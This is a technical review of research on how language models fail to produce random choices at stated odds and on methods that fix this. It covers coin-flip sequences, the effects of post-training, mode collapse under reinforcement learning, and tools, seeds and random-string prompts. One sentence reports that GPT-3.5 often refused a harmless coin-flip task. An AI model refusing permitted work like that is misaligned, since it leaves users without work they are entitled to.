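A sequence can contain exactly the right share of each option and still be easy to predict. Someone could make up ten coin flips by tossing a real coin whenever the list has equal numbers of heads and tails, and otherwise writing down whichever side has appeared less often. Every list would have five heads and five tails, but every second flip would be certain to be the opposite of the one before it. The rule can produce only 32 of the 1,024 possible lists, and anyone who knows it can predict 75% of the flips on average. The lists switch between heads and tails 78% of the time, compared with 50% for a fair coin.

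A language model can do something similar whenever it can see its earlier choices. Picking the option that has appeared less often evens out the totals but makes each choice depend on the earlier ones.

### Older models compared with people

In 2023, Bigelow and colleagues collected lists of 50 flips from several OpenAI models, with 200 lists for each of 13 stated chances of tails. In GPT-4 and one version of GPT-3.5, the average share of tails roughly followed the stated chance. But the share varied too little from list to list, and in GPT-3.5 the longest runs were too short. A simple formula that looks back at only the last five flips reproduced much of this behaviour:

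P(tails next) = 2p − (share of tails in the last five flips).

Here p is the stated chance of tails, and results below 0 count as 0 and those above 1 count as 1. When p is 0.5, the chance of another tail falls to 0.2 after four tails in the last five flips, and to 0 after five.

The formula left some patterns unexplained. GPT-3.5 repeated certain stretches of 20 flips more often than the formula predicts. When the stated chance was exactly 50%, the models mostly alternated strictly between heads and tails, which they did not do at 49% or 51%.

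Van Koevering and Kleinberg measured how predictable language models' coin-flip sequences are. They asked six language models, including GPT-4, Llama 3 and Gemma 2, for 20 flips at a time, and fitted a statistical model that predicted each flip from the previous seven. They scored its predictions by the average squared difference between the forecast and the result, with heads and tails coded as 0 and 1. For a fair coin, the best forecast is always 1/2, so the error is (1/2)², or 0.25.

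People come close to this. In an earlier study of coin flips people made up, the best predictions had an error slightly above 0.24. Knowing only that people switch sides about 60% of the time would give an error of 0.6 × 0.4, or 0.24.

Most of the models were more predictable than people. Llama 3 had an error of 0.149 in one set of lists. It switched between heads and tails 65% of the time, which alone would give an error of about 0.23, so longer patterns probably account for much of the remaining predictability. For example, 97% of its lists began with HTHH. Its successor, Llama 3.1, had an error of 0.248, slightly better than people. GPT-3.5 also did about as well as people at high temperatures, but it often refused the task, and about 80% of its responses at those temperatures were unusable.

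Raising the temperature made the patterns less rigid but did not remove them. Most of the models still averaged around five switches between heads and tails in eight flips, compared with an average of 3.5 for a fair coin.

Copying from the training data is an unlikely explanation. Van Koevering and Kleinberg searched 500,000 documents each from Wikipedia and C4, a large collection of web pages, and found no list of ten or more coin flips. They also gave each model the first few flips of a list it had written earlier and asked for the rest. The new flips matched the original ones only about half the time, as they would by chance.

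### Showing a model its earlier choices

Gemini 2.5 Pro spread its digits evenly when it had all its earlier choices in context, but it also avoided repeats. Gu and colleagues found negative correlations between digits up to about ten choices apart, so the model tended to avoid its recent values, not just the last one.

A model's choices can be much more regular than random ones. In one published history, the first ten choices include every digit exactly once, and so do the next ten. Ten random digits are all different about once in 2,756 attempts, so two such blocks in a row would occur about once in 7.6 million. After 60 choices, eight digits had appeared six times each, one had appeared five times, and one seven times.

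Only 4 and 6 were missing from the last ten of those 60 choices. Gemini's printed answer to this prompt was 4, and in a longer history that begins with the same 60 digits, the next digit is 6. The summary of the model's reasoning before it answered 4 correctly states the rule of independence, calling the earlier digits irrelevant, and describes an imaginary die roll that came up 1. The answer matched neither the rule nor the imaginary roll.

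When the prompt showed only the last value, the model couldn't see its earlier choices to even out their counts. It kept switching between a few favoured values, so neighbouring choices tended to differ and choices two places apart tended to be alike. One reasoning summary from this condition includes the sentence "The past has absolutely no bearing on the present."

A full history did not always correct the frequencies either. Gemini 2.5 Pro's draws from a normal distribution improved but still did not match the bell curve, perhaps because it is harder to keep a tally for a curve than for ten digits. Even with ten digits, Qwen3-32B did not choose each one equally often.

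*Do Language Models Mix?* repeated its stated-odds task with a record of the model's earlier choices in the prompt. Each of the six models chose ten times in a row between two letters, such as J and F. In a control condition, each model also made ten choices without the record. The table shows how often each model chose the letter named in the instruction when that letter's stated probability was 1/2.

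| Model | Without the record | With the record |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 4 31B | 74% | 50% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 66% | 50% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 63% | 51% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 94% | 55% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 37% | 49% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 88% | 65% |

The record brought five of the six models close to an even split, but only because they switched letters in 80% to 99% of consecutive choices. An opponent who always guessed the other letter would have been right at least 80% of the time. Nemotron switched only 41% of the time and kept its preference for the named letter. It chose that letter eight or nine times out of ten in 26 of its 48 sequences, while a fair coin would do so in about three.

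The letter counts within each sequence were also too even. Of the 1,024 possible sequences of ten choices, 252 contain five of each letter, so independent choices at even odds would produce a five-five split 24.6% of the time, or in about 12 of 48 sequences. All 48 of Gemma 4's sequences had this split, as did 46 of Qwen3.8's.

These two models also stayed too close to the expected count when the odds were uneven. When the named letter had a probability of 1/3, Gemma 4 chose it exactly three times out of ten in 44 of its 48 sequences, and Qwen3.8 did so in 41. Independent choices would give exactly three in about 12 sequences. The prompt did not say how long the sequence would be, so the models could not have planned for three out of ten. But choosing the letter every third time would produce that total, and would also explain why both models almost never started a sequence with it.

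Across all the uneven odds, the record helped much less. Gemma 4 chose the less likely letter 361 times and Qwen3.8 chose it 348 times, each about half of the 666 times expected from the stated odds. The other four models still chose the likelier letter almost every time. Haiku, for example, chose the less likely letter 5 times in 960, compared with an expected 166.

### Lists written in a single response

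When a model writes a whole list at once, it can build the list to fit the target. GPT-4o's identical lists of 20 coin flips are a clear example, since two lists of fair flips would match only about once in a million times.

Jang and colleagues found that the order within GPT-4o's lists depended on the target distribution. For a fair coin, the correlation between neighbouring flips was −0.49, because GPT-4o mostly alternated between heads and tails. For five options with unequal odds, it was +0.55, because the model grouped equal values together. In both cases the proportions fit the target, but the order did not resemble that of random draws.

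Gu and colleagues asked models for 1,024 digits in one response, and some of the lists repeated every ten values. If such a cycle contains each digit once, all ten digits appear almost equally often, but a reader who has seen the first ten values can predict the rest. The models also often wrote the wrong number of values.

The newer models Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 produced lists that passed Singh's test for an even spread but failed the tests of independence. All their lists of 125 numbers had significant autocorrelation. When the models gave one number at a time, they tended to give the same number repeatedly, such as 7 for the range from 1 to 10.

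In a series of fair coin flips, each side has a probability of 1/2 at every step. Richardeau and colleagues checked how often open models came close to this when asked to write random sequences of two symbols. They counted a step as roughly even if neither symbol was more than twice as likely as the other, so each symbol's probability could be anywhere from 1/3 to 2/3. For most pairs of symbols, fewer than a quarter of the steps qualified. At the other steps, the model's probabilities largely determined the symbol before the software made its random draw.

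These patterns differ enough between models to reveal which one wrote a sequence. Richardeau and colleagues trained a classifier to identify which of 237 model versions had produced a set of 32 sequences. Some versions differed only in temperature or standing instructions. The classifier was right 77% of the time, compared with about 0.4% for guessing. Fair, independent flips would have contained no information about their source.

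### Whether this is the gambler's fallacy

Someone who believes that tails is due after several heads would produce sequences much like these, with too many switches, too few long runs and totals that are too even. Bigelow and colleagues based their five-flip formula on a psychological theory that people commit the gambler's fallacy because they can remember only a few recent outcomes. But a model that represents flips as independent could produce the same sequences if it treats the request as one for balanced totals. If a prompt asks for each letter with probability 1/2 and then lists all the earlier choices, a reader could reasonably suppose that the list is there for a purpose.

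Several results fit this second explanation better. With five unequal options, GPT-4o grouped equal values together, which fills a quota but is the opposite of what an expectation that streaks end would produce. A belief about streaks also shouldn't produce strict alternation at 50% but not at 51%. And when Van Koevering and Kleinberg told Llama 3 to write its flips without spaces, its switching rate fell from 65% to 38%, from too many switches to too few, though spacing shouldn't affect a belief that tails is due.

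The wording of the task also affects how often models switch between outcomes. Van Koevering and Kleinberg tried eight descriptions of a random process, and the one that produced the most switching asked for 20 patients to be assigned at random to treatment or control. Llama 3.1 switched 80% of the time on that prompt. People who run trials often want groups of equal size, so a model could easily assume that the request included balance. But the prompt asked only for equal probability, and a doctor who noticed the alternation could guess which group the next patient would join.

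A model that happens to begin with J, F, J may also go on alternating without any belief or quota, because it is continuing a pattern in the text. Van Koevering and Kleinberg found that most models continued the start of a list with a similar mix of pairs such as HT and HH. Bigelow and colleagues found that a version of GPT-3.5 switched from irregular flips to exact repetition after enough copies of a short pattern.

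An experiment could distinguish between these explanations by giving a model the same invented record, four heads in a row, in three prompts. The first would say that a fair coin produced the flips and ask for the chance of heads on the next one. The second would present the flips as the model's own choices, with even odds, and ask for the next choice. The third would repeat the second, but add that the totals need not balance and tell the model to make each choice as if it were the first. Each prompt would need a control without the record, because a model may favour heads or tails to begin with.

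| Explanation | Forecast for the coin | Model's own choice | Own choice when totals need not balance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The model believes tails is due | Heads below 50% | More tails | More tails |
| The model is balancing the totals | Heads at 50% | More tails | Same as without the record |
| The model is continuing the pattern | Heads at 50% or above | More heads | More heads |

The forecasting prompt should describe something less familiar than a coin, since a model may have memorised the textbook answer for coins. More than one explanation may be true of the same model, so the experiment should measure both the direction and the size of the shift in probabilities that each prompt causes.

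## Why a model that knows the odds does not follow them

Suppose a model is prompted to choose A with probability 70% and B with probability 30%. The model has to understand the instruction and also turn those percentages into the right logits at the token where it makes the choice.

### Where the odds have to go

At temperature 1, a model chooses between two single tokens at 70/30 odds when their logits differ by about 0.85. Jang and colleagues measured gaps from 3.75 to over 16 in GPT-4o, depending on the target distribution. With a gap of 14, the model would choose the less likely token about once in 1.2 million calls.

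Even at the maximum temperature of 2, the less likely option would come up only about once in 1,100 calls. A temperature of about 17 would correct this gap, but it wouldn't suit every request. It would turn a gap of 3.75 into a 55/45 choice, so the right temperature depends on how wrong the original gap was.

If the options are "move left" and "move right", the gap between the logits has to be correct at the second word. Sampling a number from a continuous distribution is harder because the model needs a different set of correct logits at each step. Suppose a model writes a draw from the standard normal distribution one digit at a time. After the sign, the first digit should be 0 with probability 68%, 1 with probability 27% and 2 with probability 4%. The odds for the next digit depend on the first: a 0 should follow "0." 12% of the time and "1." 17% of the time.

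If a model reasons in writing first, the total probability of B is

P(B) = Σ P(r) × P(B given r),

where r stands for each piece of reasoning the model might write. The reasoning can settle the answer completely without breaking the odds, as long as 30% of it leads to B. But then some token in the reasoning has to provide the randomness. A model could, for instance, think of a number from 1 to 10 and choose A for 1 to 7 and B for 8 to 10. But if GPT-4o favoured 7 inside its reasoning as strongly as it does in its answers, it would nearly always choose A.

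A model can also settle what it will write before producing any text. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026) found that post-trained models had largely settled on a topic for an open-ended reply before the first token, while base models had not. When the reply was started on a different topic, the model became less certain about what came next. Post-trained models were also unusually certain when continuing their own text. For Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, the median unnormalised entropy per token was 0.02 in its own replies and 1.74 on web pages. For comparison, a 70/30 choice has an entropy of 0.61. A low median is not a fault in itself, because most tokens in a reply don't involve a random choice, but it shows how little randomness is normally available.

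### Before and after post-training

Jang and colleagues compared base models with their instruction-tuned versions on five target distributions: a fair coin, a 70/30 choice, an even choice among five options, and two uneven choices among five options. The table shows the average total variation distance from the target.

| Model family | Base model | Instruction-tuned model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.19 | 0.34 |
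| Mistral-7B | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.20 | 0.54 |

For comparison, a policy that ignores the odds and chooses evenly among the options would score 0.18 on average, and one that always gives the most likely answer would score 0.54. The base models were therefore no better overall than the even-choice policy, although they beat it on the 70/30 choice and on one of the uneven five-way choices. The tuned Qwen model had exactly the same error as the most-likely-answer policy on all five targets.

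Tuning improved one result, reducing Llama's error on the 70/30 choice from 0.15 to 0.02. The tuned model may have followed the odds, or it may have happened to prefer A by about the right amount. Swapping the two probabilities would distinguish these explanations.

The developers of the open model OLMo-2 released versions from each stage of its training, so Jang and colleagues could see when the error grew. It was 0.236 in the base model, 0.321 after training on example answers, 0.411 after training on pairs of better and worse answers, and 0.442 after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Each stage builds on the one before, so these figures don't show what any stage would do alone.

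More training doesn't always have this effect. Qwen2.5-Coder is a Qwen2.5 base model that was trained on trillions more tokens but not trained to follow instructions. Its error was 0.168, slightly below the base model's 0.203.

In another experiment, Jang and colleagues subtracted a base model's weights from those of its tuned version, then added back a fraction α of the difference:

weights = base + α × (tuned − base).

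The prompt stayed the same throughout. As α rose from 0 to 1 to 1.25, the error rose from 0.198 to 0.459 to 0.519 for Qwen2.5, and from 0.236 to 0.317 to 0.410 for OLMo-2 after its first stage of tuning. This is good evidence that the change in the weights, and not just the chat format that tuned models use, causes much of the error. The values at 1.25 are less informative, because exaggerating a model's training could damage it in other ways.

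Gu and colleagues saw a similar change in the probabilities of single digits. With written reasoning switched off, Qwen3-8B put 97% of its probability on two of the ten digits, while its base model gave no digit more than 14%.

Ansari made the most precise comparison, by calculating the probability of every whole number in a range instead of counting replies. In all 15 pairs of base and tuned models, the tuned model was further from an even spread over the numbers 1 to 30. The distance rose from 0.145 to 0.260 for SmolLM2-1.7B and from 0.135 to 0.966 for Gemma 3 4B, whose tuned version gave 17 a probability of more than 99.9%. Keeping only the most probable tokens, up to a combined probability of 95%, typically added 0.035 to the distance, so the sampling software was not the main cause.

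The most likely number changed after tuning in 12 of the 15 pairs of base and tuned models. Tuning therefore usually did more than strengthen an existing preference. Qwen3-1.7B's base model preferred 17, but the tuned version chose 15 with probability 99.3% and almost never chose 17. Some of these changes may come from the prompts, since the base models saw two worked examples and the tuned models did not.

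Tuned models also avoided numbers that don't look random. They almost never chose the ends of the range, and they rarely chose multiples of 10, which base models chose about as often as they would if every number were equally likely. The psychologists Kubovy and Psotka suggested that people avoid the ends of a range because they want their answer to seem spontaneous. The tuned models may have learned a similar idea of what a random number should look like.

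*Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (West and Potts, 2025) compared Llama-3.1 base models with four post-trained versions, at 8 and 70 billion parameters. When asked for one number from 0 to 10, both base models slightly favoured 7, and the post-trained versions favoured it much more strongly. When asked for ten numbers at once, the base models most often gave lists with three repeats, as a random generator would. The post-trained versions all most often gave lists with no repeats, which make up about 0.15% of random lists.

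The post-trained models also did worse in games because they were predictable. In a hiding game with seven places, the opponent could see the model's probabilities and always searched the place the model was most likely to choose. A model that chose evenly among the places would win 86% of rounds. The 70-billion-parameter base model won 76%, while its post-trained versions won between 31% and 53%.

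### Why training on the best answer concentrates probability

Training a model to predict text gives it a reason to match frequencies. Suppose 70% of the texts in which a passage appears continue with A and 30% with B. If the model gives A the probability p, its average prediction loss is

−0.7 ln p − 0.3 ln(1 − p),

which is lowest at p = 0.7.

Suppose 70% of human raters like answer A and 30% like answer B, and the model gets a reward of 1 each time a rater likes its answer. If the model answers A with probability p, its average reward is 0.7p + 0.3(1 − p), or 0.3 + 0.4p. This is highest at p = 1, so the model should always answer A, even though 30% of raters prefer B. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) described the general result that if one answer has the highest reward, maximising reward alone puts all the probability on it.

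Developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the base model's probabilities. The standard measure of that movement is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, and a coefficient β sets how heavily it counts. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, examine the probabilities that are best under this combined objective. For two answers, their result can be written as

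new logit gap = base logit gap + (reward of A − reward of B) / β.

A small difference in reward can therefore have a large effect. With β = 0.1, a difference of 0.4 adds 4 to the gap, which turns an even choice into 98/2. With β = 0.001, a difference of 0.014 adds 14, the size of GPT-4o's gap. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether GPT-4o's gap arose this way, but by this formula a weak preference for one answer would be enough to produce it.

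If both answers earn the same reward, the formula leaves the gap unchanged. A base model that answers heads 60% of the time would keep doing so, even if the prompt specifies 50%. Reducing β wouldn't help, because there is no difference in reward to amplify.

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026) argue in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* that training without a KL penalty can concentrate probability on one of several answers that earn equal rewards. The push towards an answer depends on its current probability multiplied by its advantage, which is how far its reward exceeds the average. Suppose a model chooses A 50% of the time, B 30% and an invalid answer 20%, and that A and B each earn 1 while the invalid answer earns 0. The average reward is 0.8, so A and B each have an advantage of 0.2. The push is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 for A and 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 for B,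 so A's lead grows even though B earns the same reward.

Sinha and colleagues call the resulting collapse inevitable, but their equation suggests a limit when answers are equally good. As invalid answers become rare, the advantages of A and B shrink towards zero, and so does the pressure driving their probabilities apart. If A and B were the only possible answers from the start, there would be no such pressure. Chance differences in sampling could still favour one of them.

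*Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) blames the "reverse" KL divergence that training minimises. It penalises a model heavily for giving probability to answers that are unlikely under the ideal distribution, but less for leaving out good ones. GX-Chen and colleagues reply that the ideal distribution is often already concentrated, so even perfect training would produce a concentrated result. Their account is more convincing for a simple A-or-B choice, because a network can represent any odds between two tokens without leaving one out.

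*Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) reports that variety kept falling without the KL penalty, and that including the penalty preserved some variety but lowered accuracy in training.

Reinforcement learning can't be the whole explanation, because Mistral's error also rose, and Jang and colleagues say it was post-trained only on example answers. But training on examples can also concentrate probability on one answer. If the examples include one reply to each prompt, the loss is lowest when the model gives that reply with certainty. A model trained on a single example of a request for a random number, answered with 17, would learn to answer 17. This might also explain why tuned models' most common answers often differ from those of their base models, although Ansari did not examine the training examples.

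In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) trained models, including GPT-4.1 mini and Gemma 4, to favour one side of a disagreement about values, such as individualism over collectivism. When trained on example answers, the models soon chose that side on nearly all new questions. With more training, they also became worse at taking the other side when explicitly told to, especially with a weaker KL penalty. This shows that training towards one answer can make a model less responsive to instructions that call for another, although the experiment did not involve stated odds.

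### Describing a distribution and drawing from it

Jang and colleagues also tried ten prompts on GPT-4o with the same five targets. In eight, they asked for one choice per call, in some cases adding examples, step-by-step instructions or a warning about bias. In the other two, they asked the model to describe the distribution, either by listing example outcomes or by stating the probabilities.

| Type of prompt | Average error |
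| --- | --- |
| Plain request for one choice | 0.52 |
| One choice, with a sampling procedure to work through | 0.48 |
| One choice, with step-by-step reasoning | 0.43 |
| List of example outcomes | 0.03 |
| Stated probabilities | 0.03 |

Even with the best of the eight prompts for a single choice, GPT-4o was much closer to the policy of always choosing the most likely answer, at 0.54, than to the target.

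The 0.03 does not show that GPT-4o understood chance, because the prompts stated the odds, and a model that reads "A 70%, B 30%" can describe the distribution by copying it. The result does rule out misreading as the reason GPT-4o failed to follow the odds, since it had taken in the instruction. Better evidence of understanding comes from survey questions whose results were not in the prompt, where describing the distribution of answers was also more accurate than simulating respondents one at a time.

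If a model is supposed to pick an option 70% of the time, "70%" is always the right answer when it is asked for the odds, so it should give that answer nearly all the probability. But when it is asked to choose, it should give the option itself only 70% of the probability. Training a model to reliably give its best answer can therefore improve its descriptions of the odds while making its choices less random.

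### A missing sampler, a lost ability or a useful habit

Because models failed when tested with separate calls, Zhao and colleagues conclude that language models "lack a functional internal sampler". They add that their results don't prove that future models or training methods must fail too.

The conclusion is correct in one sense, but it explains little, because the sampling software already makes the draw and a model that answers in one token doesn't need a sampler of its own. Jang and colleagues make this point when they describe the failure as one of calibration, not randomness. Some base models also produce near-even probabilities, which shows that a network can supply the probabilities a fair draw needs. Zhao and colleagues tested only post-trained models, so they could not have seen this difference between base and post-trained models.

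*The Randomness Floor* claims more broadly that language models "cannot be random". It measures how far a model's next-token probabilities are from an even spread over its whole vocabulary, on a scale from 0 (even) to 1 (all the probability on one token). Three large transformers, the type of network behind most language models, averaged about 0.30 even when the prompt was empty or meaningless.

A random choice doesn't require an even spread over the whole vocabulary. If a model with 128,000 tokens put half the probability on "heads" and half on "tails", it would score 0.94 and look highly non-random, even though this is a perfect coin flip. A score of 0.30 is equivalent to an even spread over nearly 4,000 tokens, far more than a fair choice between two requires. The 0.30 figure is also hard to reconcile with the results of Asvin G. and Lindsey, who found a median entropy equivalent to a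 score of about 0.85 for a similar Llama model on web pages.

Transformers can learn to use random numbers if training rewards it. *Learning Randomized Algorithms with Transformers* (von Oswald, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2024) trained small transformers with a random seed as part of their input. In one task, the network reads a series of items, can't store them all, and must then recall whichever one it is asked for. Suppose it can store 10 out of 20. If it always keeps the first ten, it is right whenever it is asked for one of those and always fails on the other ten. If it uses the seed to choose which ten to keep, it has a 50% chance of recalling any item it is asked for.

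The random strategy and the deterministic one are both right half the time on average, so ordinary training does not favour the random one. This follows from a general principle due to the computer scientist Andrew Yao. A randomised strategy's average loss is an average over seeds, so at least one fixed seed does at least as well. The transformers that von Oswald and colleagues trained to minimise average loss did not use the seed to vary their answers.

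To encourage randomising, the researchers gave extra weight to the inputs on which the network did worst. They raised the loss on each input to a power q, averaged the results and took the q-th root. With q = 2, always storing the first ten items gives √½, or about 0.71, while storing a random ten gives 0.5. Transformers trained with this kind of objective learned to use the seed. These were small networks built for specific tasks, and their randomness came from outside, but the experiment shows that the transformer design itself does not prevent randomising.

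Another explanation is that post-training suppresses base models' partial ability to follow odds. The comparisons above clearly show that post-training makes choices less varied. They are weaker evidence that it destroys an ability to follow odds, because the base models in the study by Jang and colleagues did about as well as someone who ignored the odds. Gupta and colleagues likewise found that base models mostly favoured heads by a similar amount whatever bias the prompt stated. Base models mainly lose variety in post-training, and variety helps when the target is an even spread but not when the odds are unequal.

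Models may also have learned to give the most likely answer because users usually want it. If a model assigns an answer a 90% chance of being correct, giving it every time is better than giving something else in 10% of replies. West and Potts found that models with higher scores on standard benchmarks tended to do worse on their tests of randomness. They compared only ten versions of Llama-3.1, so the result may not hold for other models, but we would expect it if the same training improves factual answers and reduces variety.

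Developers might accept or overlook the problem because a grader who sees only one reply can't tell that the model gives everyone the same random number. Always answering A is still not a good response to a request for 70/30 odds, because the user has asked for the answer to vary.

Preferring the most likely answer and failing to follow odds are therefore separate, even if the same training causes both. Experiments by Dierking and colleagues suggest that developers could fix the failure and keep the preference. After one-sided training, the researchers trained models only to recognise which answer matched a given set of values. This restored much of the models' ability to take the other side when told to, while mostly preserving what they chose by default.

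## How to get properly random choices from a model

Several methods can make a model's choices follow stated probabilities. They differ in where the random number comes from and in what turns it into a choice.

| Repair | Source of randomness | What makes the choice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random-number tool | A generator outside the model | The model |
| Code that the model writes | A generator in the code's environment | The model's code |
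| Random number in the prompt | The developer's software | The model |
| Random-looking text | The sampling of the model's own tokens | The model |
| Accepting or rejecting proposals | An outside coin and the sampling of tokens | The model |
| Stated probabilities | A generator outside the model | Ordinary software |

### A random-number tool

An external randomiser is a tool outside the model that supplies random numbers on request. *Do Language Models Mix?* gave six models this tool for its stated-odds task, in which a model chooses between two letters with given probabilities. The tool returned a new number from 0 up to, but not including, 1. A model could request up to four numbers and use them in any way or not at all. For example, to choose J with probability 1/4, it could request one number and choose J if the number was below 0.25.

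The table shows each model's average error across the nine stated probabilities, in percentage points. The last column gives the error that chance alone would produce if a model followed the odds exactly.

| Model | Without the tool | With the tool | Exact play |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 16.8 | 2.1 | 2.5 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 18.7 | 2.7 | 2.5 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 15.5 | 3.0 | 2.5 |
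| Gemma 4 31B | 17.6 | 0.9 | 1.3 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 18.4 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 18.7 | 1.0 | 1.3 |

With the tool, all six models were about as accurate as exact play. Haiku, which had never chosen the less likely letter without the tool, chose it 179 times out of 960 with the tool. The expected number was 166.

The models used the random-number tool almost every time on this task, but some often didn't use it in a competitive game. Allowing four draws creates another risk. A model biased against an option that has a 1/10 probability could draw again whenever that option came up, which would cut the option's probability to 1 in 10,000. The results show no sign of this, but developers can rule it out by allowing only one draw.

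### Code that the model writes

Many assistants can write and run code, so they can use a random number generator such as Python's. Gu and colleagues let Gemini models do this in a sandbox, an isolated environment for running code. The models wrote sensible programs that called Python's random-integer function, but the sandbox behaved deterministically from one call to the next.

The likely cause was the seed. The programs rarely set one, the sandbox kept nothing from earlier calls, and Gu and colleagues suspect that the sandbox started each run from the same seed. If that seed were 42, Python's function for a random whole number from 1 to 100 would return 82 first in every run. Testing 1,000 numbers from a single run would not reveal the problem, so the tester has to compare the first numbers from several runs.

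Gu and colleagues then told the models to seed the generator differently on each run, for example from the current time. Gemini 3.0 Pro did so reliably and its draws came out right, but the Gemini 2.5 models sometimes omitted the seeding line. Even with the instruction, some numbers could come up too often when several calls ran at almost the same moment, because programs that read the same time from the clock get the same seed and therefore the same number.

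Asking the model to make up a seed doesn't help, because it picks some seeds more often than others, just as it does with numbers. It is better to use a generator that can't be seeded, such as Python's SystemRandom, which takes its numbers from the operating system. Gu and colleagues suggest giving models a sampler that keeps its state between calls, so that each request continues the same series instead of restarting it.

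### A random number in the prompt

A developer can also generate a random number first and put it in the prompt. The model then only has to convert that number into a choice, which is a calculation with one right answer.

In one example, Gu and colleagues included the number 0.6394 in the prompt and asked Qwen3-32B to choose among red, green, blue, yellow, purple, pink and black with equal probability. If the range from 0 to 1 is divided into seven equal shares, 0.6394 falls in the fifth, which runs from 0.571 to 0.714. Qwen3-32B answered purple, the fifth colour in the list.

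When the options have different probabilities, each gets a share of the range from 0 to 1 equal to its probability. If left has a probability of 20%, right 40%, up 30% and down 10%, then left covers 0 to 0.2, right 0.2 to 0.6, up 0.6 to 0.9 and down 0.9 to 1, so the random number 0.6394 means up. For a continuous distribution, the model uses the random number as a fraction and finds the value with that fraction of the distribution below it. Given 0.0250 and a normal distribution with a mean of −23 and a standard deviation of 1, Qwen3-32B correctly worked out that the value is 1.96 standard deviations below the mean, or −24.96.

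Small models can't always convert random numbers into samples correctly. Among the Qwen3 models, those with at least 4 billion parameters passed a chi-square test on the digits 0 to 9, while those with 0.6 and 1.7 billion failed. Sampling from the normal distribution required at least 8 billion. The four models that passed on digits all had a p-value of 0.23. We would expect their p-values to be identical if they converted the same random numbers without mistakes.

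The prompt needs a new number for every call, and the software that supplies it must not restart from a fixed seed. The two numbers in these examples are the first two that Python's standard generator produces from the seed 42. A fixed seed is harmless in an experiment, where other researchers may want to repeat the draws, but it would let an opponent in a game predict every choice.

Gu and colleagues also tested whether models could work out the output of a pseudo-random generator without running any code. They gave each model the generator's code and a seed, then compared its answer with the program's output.

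| Model | Correct digit from 0 to 9 | Decimal correct to within 0.01 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 21.3% | 19.9% |
| Qwen3-4B | 92.6% | 96.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 97.5% | 97.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.3% | 92.3% |

Errors in 2.5% of draws can shift the overall frequencies by at most 2.5 percentage points, so the best of these results are good enough for many purposes. The models struggled with a generator for the normal distribution, which needs two random numbers per draw. By the second number, the generator's internal number had grown too large for the models to multiply correctly.

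Simulating a pseudorandom number generator is an impressive calculation for a model, but an impractical way to get random choices. It takes a long piece of reasoning to produce one number, and someone still has to supply a different seed each time. Anyone who can do that can usually supply a random number instead.

### Randomness from text that the model writes

A model with no tools and no random number in its prompt can still get randomness from the sampling of its tokens. When it answers directly, it puts nearly all the probability on one token, so sampling hardly affects the choice. Writing a long meaningless string first gives sampling many more chances to affect the output.

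Misaki and Akiba (2025), in *String Seed of Thought*, built a prompt on this idea. The model first writes a random string and then uses it to make a choice with the stated odds. The prompt doesn't specify a method, so the model has to work one out. A common one is to add up the characters' numerical codes and take the remainder after division. Suppose a model has to choose A with probability 70% and writes "k7Q". The codes are 107, 55 and 81, which add up to 243, and the remainder after division by 10 is 3. If remainders from 0 to 6 mean A and 7 to 9 mean B, the model chooses A.

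Adding many characters works because their biases largely cancel. Suppose the choice between two options depends on whether the sum of the character codes is odd or even, and each code is even 70% of the time. One character gives a 70/30 choice. With five independent characters, the probabilities differ from 50% by only half a percentage point, and with 16, by less than one in a million. Misaki and Akiba proved a general result of this kind for independent characters. They also proved that a more elaborate calculation, called a hash, can handle characters that depend on earlier ones, as long as each remains partly unpredictable.

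They tested five models from 2024 and 2025 on several choices, including a 70/30 choice and an uneven choice among nine options. The scores below are 1,000 times the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures the difference between two distributions. A perfect match scores 0, and always choosing the likelier option scores 117 on the 70/30 choice.

| Model | 70/30, plain request | 70/30, with string | Nine options, plain request | Nine options, with string |
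| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 117 | 9.6 | 290 | 34 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 111 | 3.5 | 297 | 45 |
| o4-mini | 86 | 13 | 62 | 19 |
| QwQ-32B | 110 | 2.5 | 261 | 11 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 70 | 1.5 | 138 | 18 |

QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1, which write especially long reasoning, came close to a pseudo-random generator, which scored 1.9 and 14 with the same number of draws. The method also worked when Misaki and Akiba gave R1 up to 64 options. The best alternative was 50 differently worded prompts with the options in random order. This worked well when the options were meant to be equally likely, because it cancelled the model's preference for certain positions, but it did not work well for uneven probabilities. R1 also played rock-paper-scissors against ten programs designed to exploit patterns. It roughly broke even when it used a string and scored lower when it was simply told to play randomly.

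The method fails when a model can't do the arithmetic, which is common below about 8 billion parameters, or when it takes a shortcut. For example, QwQ-32B sometimes used only the first character of its string, and if that character is usually the same, the choice will be too. Misaki and Akiba also found that strings became more complex after longer reasoning, even at temperature 0. But at that temperature, the same prompt should still lead to the same string and the same choice every time, however complex the string is.

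The random strings that models write are biased. Guo, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *Mutual Debiasing via Dual-Seed Comparison for Probabilistic Sampling in Large Language Models*, asked six models for random strings of 16 characters, with 95 characters to choose from. In 1,000 strings, Kimi-K2.5 used only 29 of the 95, and Claude Opus 4.6 used 68. Even Gemini 3.1 Pro, which used 94, chose some far more often than others. Qwen3.5-27B repeatedly started its strings with "K7mP9xQ2".

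### Comparing two strings

Guo and colleagues propose a method called Dual-Seed Comparison to reduce the effect of these biases. The model follows fixed steps in a single response:

1. Write two strings of 16 characters.
2. Shuffle the characters within each string.
3. Compare the strings position by position. Write 1 if the first string's character has the higher code, and 0 if it has the lower code or the two are the same.
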